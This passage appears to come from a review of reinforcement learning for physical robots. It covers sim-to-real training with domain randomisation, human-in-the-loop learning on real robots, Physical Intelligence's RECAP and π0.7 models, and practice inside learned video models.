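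The reward is also less certain than in Go, because a person or a trained network has to judge whether a shirt is folded well enough, and either can be wrong. Most household and factory tasks have no opponent that improves along with the robot.

### Training in many imperfect simulators

Sim-to-real transfer means training a controller in simulation and running it on a physical robot. The policy may come to rely on details that the simulator gets wrong, so researchers often train it in many versions of the simulator, each with different physical settings. This is called domain randomisation. The policy learns to maximise its average reward over all the versions:

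$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[R(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one choice of settings, such as friction and mass, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution from which the program draws $\xi$, and $R(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ with those settings.

Huxiu's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026) gives an example from LATENT, a system that taught a humanoid robot to play tennis. Its simulator varied how much of its speed a ball kept after a bounce, from 71% to 79%. Without air resistance, a ball dropped from one metre would rebound to between 50 and 62 cm. A policy that works across the whole range does not need the exact value for a particular ball, but engineers still have to choose the range. A range that is too narrow may leave out the real value, and one that is too wide may make the policy slow and cautious.

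OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated part of the choice of how much to vary the simulator's settings. Training started with fixed settings, and the program widened their ranges whenever the policy did well. An ordinary algorithm computed which faces to turn, and the learned policy controlled the fingers. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns but only 20% of those that needed 26, with ten attempts at each. It could still make most of the movements while wearing a rubber glove, which it had not done in training.

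Researchers at the University of Zurich trained their racing drone, Swift, using simulation and a small amount of real flight data. They measured how the drone's real movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added these differences to the simulator. The policy then took less than an hour to train. In 2023, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But it had learned only one track, and its vision system depended on the surroundings looking as they had during training.

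Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, has achieved some of the best recent results. Its simulator has to be especially accurate because, as *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (2026) points out, a human opponent can exploit any kind of shot that the simulator gets wrong, much as Wang and colleagues' adversary exploited KataGo. The researchers modelled how a hard-hit ball buckles against the table, and used real measurements to correct the remaining errors.

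Ace's policies went directly from simulation to matches. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had trained about 20 hours a week and played for more than ten years, according to heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. It won only one of seven games against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace won matches under official rules against seven ranked professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world. The company's engineers improved the system between these matches, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from further reinforcement learning.

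Ace also depends on cameras that measure the ball's spin and a fast arm designed for table tennis. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) suggests that, with more match data and better policies, the current hardware could beat the world's top-ranked man, but warns that leading players may adapt to it. The training method can be used for other sports, but each would need its own simulator and probably its own machine.

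Humanoid robots must also keep their balance. LATENT learned short pieces of human tennis movement, then used reinforcement learning in simulation to correct and combine them. The human movement data gave the policy a starting point, as recorded games did for AlphaStar. In August 2026, LATENT's robot kept up rallies of more than 20 shots with people, though this was a demonstration at an opening ceremony. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that humanoids in the table tennis contest at the same event relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table instead of their own cameras.

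### Learning on the robot itself

Clothes, cables and cardboard are harder to simulate than a ball in flight. Robots can instead learn from real attempts, but early methods needed many of them. Google's QT-Opt used more than 580,000 real grasps to learn to pick up objects, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). AlphaGo Zero played that many games in about eight and a half hours.

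In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues used human help to greatly reduce the number of attempts a robot needs to learn a task. Their method, HIL-SERL, begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task. The researchers also train a network to recognise from camera images whether the task is complete, and this network supplies the reward. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over with a hand controller when the robot needs correcting.

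One network chooses actions, and another estimates the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, training moves this estimate, $Q(s,a)$, toward

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is an action the policy would choose there, and $\gamma$ slightly reduces the weight of later rewards. The calculation depends on what followed an action, regardless of who chose it, so the program can learn repeatedly from old attempts, demonstrations and corrections. GRPO, by contrast, is designed for fresh attempts by the current model or a recent version of it. Half of each HIL-SERL training batch comes from demonstrations and half from practice.

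Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, together with human demonstrations and corrections, to teach robots to install computer parts, fit a timing belt with two arms, flip an object in a pan and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Almost every task took between one and two and a half hours of training on the physical robot and reached a near-perfect success rate. On average, success rates were about twice as high as those of robots trained only to imitate the same number of human demonstrations or corrections, and the robots finished 1.8 times as fast.

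Each policy learned only one task. It received positions relative to where the gripper started, so it could still succeed when the target was in a new place, and in some experiments even when someone moved the target during an attempt. This makes the skill more robust, but coping with a moved target is very different from handling a new kind of object.

*Res-HIL* (2026) tested HIL-SERL on three insertion tasks and two cable tasks. HIL-SERL learned the insertions but neither of the cable tasks. Res-HIL, which also uses human guidance but learns adjustments to an existing policy, reached 92% on the cable task that used three cameras.

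### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can provide a starting policy for many tasks. It is first trained on text and images, then trained to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares Google's first large VLA, RT-2 from July 2023, to GPT-3. Most VLAs learn by imitating people who operate robots remotely, so they also copy the operators' hesitations and mistakes.

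The company Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning to its VLA, π0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call the method RECAP. It first trains a value network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many robots. The network predicts how many steps remain until the task is complete, based on a reward that can apply to almost any task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the attempt has just succeeded}\\ -C & \text{if it has just failed}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

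The constant $C$ is large, so a failed attempt scores much worse than a slow success. RECAP then judges each action by its advantage, which compares the next $N$ steps with what the value network expected:

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the network expects a shirt to need another 600 steps, so the value is −600. Fifty steps later, it expects only 520 more. The advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the network now expected 700 more steps, the advantage would be −150. Unlike GRPO, RECAP can therefore distinguish a good movement from a bad one within the same attempt.

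The program labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task and "negative" if it isn't. The VLA trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works, it always receives the positive label. The effect follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\,P(\text{positive} \mid a)$$

Suppose the robot grips a collar from the left 70% of the time and from the right 30%. If 20% of left grips and 80% of right grips earn a positive label, then 14% of all grips are left grips with a positive label and 24% are right grips with one. Given the positive label, the model would therefore choose the right grip about 63% of the time. Bad actions remain useful in training because they teach the model what a negative label means.

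This first round of training produces a general model. To improve it at one task, Amin and colleagues first fine-tune it on demonstrations of that task, labelling every action positive. The robot then attempts the task a few hundred times, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. People mark each attempt as a success or failure. The researchers retrain the value network on all the data collected for the task and use it to calculate new labels for the actions, except for the operator's corrections, which are always labelled positive. They then retrain the policy, starting again from the general model to keep it from drifting over several rounds.

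The table shows what happened in three experiments, each with two rounds of practice.

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts within 200 seconds | 300, without corrections | Over 90% success, 50% more completed per hour |
| Assemble, label and stack a box within 600 seconds | 600 without corrections, 360 with | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many completed per hour |
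| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The box task took 1,920 attempts in total, or up to 320 hours of robot time. The robot could learn from so few attempts because it started with a competent policy.

In separate tests, the robot made espresso and folded a wider variety of laundry. Practice more than doubled its successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate, compared with the version fine-tuned only on demonstrations. That earlier version had already used advantage labels in its general training, so it wasn't trained purely by imitation. But the T-shirt experiment used no corrections, and two other learning methods did much worse with the same data, so the gain there came from the robot's own attempts and RECAP's way of learning from them.

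Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to judge results, intervene and reset the scene. They also say the robot explores little beyond random variation in its policy. RECAP mostly makes good actions more common, much as RLVR did in the small language models Yue and colleagues tested.

### A small network for the last millimetre

Updating an entire VLA after each attempt would be slow. Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, left the large model fixed and trained two small networks to improve its actions. The large model's internal description of the scene, compressed into a short list of numbers, is the "RL token" from which the small networks learn. The policy network adjusts the large model's proposed movement $\tilde a$ by minimising

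$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ includes the RL token and the robot's position. The first term favours movements with a high estimated value. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises large changes from the proposal. Without this penalty, the robot had to search too wide a range of movements, and performance fell more than when the researchers removed any other part of the method.

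In the trials, a robot drove a screw, fastened a zip tie, and plugged in a charger and an Ethernet cable. People first provided one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task. The robot then made 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced 15 minutes to five hours of data. On the critical part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. With 50 attempts in each test, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Success rates were lower when the robot did the whole task, because errors in picking up and positioning objects carried over into later steps.

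On the Ethernet task, a robot trained to imitate human corrections succeeded about as often as one trained with reinforcement learning, but was much slower. After practice with reinforcement learning, half of the robot's insertion attempts were faster than every human demonstration. It also learned to press and wiggle the connector slightly when the connector did not go in, which nobody had demonstrated. Practice can therefore produce behaviour missing from the human examples, at least when that behaviour is close to something the robot already does.

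The large model also helped, since replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary image network halved the number of successes in a given time. HIL-SERL, which starts without a VLA and chooses one small action at a time, failed to learn the Ethernet task from the same amount of data. A person still had to decide when to switch to the small network, mark successes and sometimes intervene.

### Practising inside a video model

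A learned video model might reduce the need for practice on physical robots. It predicts what a robot's camera will show next, given the current image and the robot's planned actions. The robot can then practise inside these predictions, as DreamerV3 did in games. *DayDreamer* (2022) applied an earlier version of Dreamer to physical robots. A four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or demonstrations. This is rare evidence that learning from scratch can work on a real robot, although the researchers designed a detailed reward for standing and moving.

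Newer projects start with a VLA and a video model. The video model makes GRPO practical because it can restart from exactly the same image as often as needed, whereas a person can hardly lay out a crumpled shirt the same way eight times. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a video model on both successful and failed attempts, because a model trained only on successes could show a cup rising even when the gripper had missed it. It then applies GRPO inside the video model, runs the improved policy on the robot, and uses the new real attempts to improve the video model before repeating the cycle.

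*World-Gymnast* (2026) tested whether practice in a video model helps a real robot. It reports better real-world performance from training with new instructions, with distracting objects added to the starting image, and with an image taken from the robot just before the task. Testing on a real robot matters because a policy can do well in a video model by exploiting the model's errors. The results are encouraging for small changes in a scene, but they don't show that video practice can prepare a robot for a completely unfamiliar room.

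Learned models can also help with one part of a physical task. In *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (2026), a network trained on real ball flights predicted incoming shots. The robot hit and returned more balls with this network than with a physics-based predictor, and its returns were faster and had more spin.

Hassabis argued in a May 2026 interview with Semafor that text-to-video models could be the key to general-purpose robotics. He said that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world" and that planning with images would almost certainly be necessary. DeepMind has since released Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) describe as simulating interactive worlds in real time with advanced physics.

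Video is a plausible source of general knowledge because there is far more of it than robot data. It shows how doors open and liquids pour in many places that no robot has visited. But it doesn't directly record force or friction, and a realistic picture of a plug entering a socket may be a millimetre off. *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026) warns that even the strong video model it uses may become less accurate with new scenes, camera angles or robot bodies. A general robot would need the model most in these situations.

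In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder, who worked on Physical Intelligence's later model π0.7, expects researchers to turn real scenes into conventional physics simulators and train robots there instead. He thinks the main research problem left is making reinforcement learning work for robotics. A conventional simulator has explicit laws of motion but needs an accurate copy of each scene, while a video model can start from a photograph but has to learn the physics.

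### Whether practice makes robots more general

The clearest gains so far are in reliability and speed at tasks that people chose in advance. π∗0.6 folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. That demonstration did not compare versions with and without practice, so the model's ability to generalize may have come from its broad training across many robots and settings.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the specialists' skills in one model. They trained π0.7 on human demonstrations, videos of people, web data and robots' own attempts, including those that π∗0.6 made while practising. Each attempt came with a description of its speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions specify fast, high-quality movement without mistakes, much as RECAP always gives the positive label.

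Without further training for each task, π0.7 matched the separate π∗0.6 specialists on the espresso, laundry and box tasks, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. A version trained without the robots' recorded attempts did worse on all these tasks. The recordings came from ordinary tests as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But it shows that one model can learn skills that specialists gained through practice without repeating that practice.

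π0.7 also followed instructions of three to six steps in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and did so much better than earlier models. It folded T-shirts on a type of robot that had never trained on laundry, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot. A person could talk it through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. On unusually worded instructions, it did better when a second model generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. This gives Hassabis's argument some support, although here the pictures guided the robot's actions and did not replace its practice.

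Ai and colleagues attribute this breadth to varied data and detailed instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training data growing from tens of thousands of remotely operated attempts to tens of thousands of hours of experience from many robots. Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without training for them specifically, and attributes this to its pretraining on first-person human video and recordings of remotely operated robots. These gains come from learning to predict human and robot behaviour, and neither example shows that reinforcement learning caused them.

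General models still need extra training for particular jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload data and fine-tune a model for their own robots. Reinforcement learning has made robots faster and more reliable, and models like π0.7 can combine the resulting skills. There is still only weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes robots better at tasks they have never practised.
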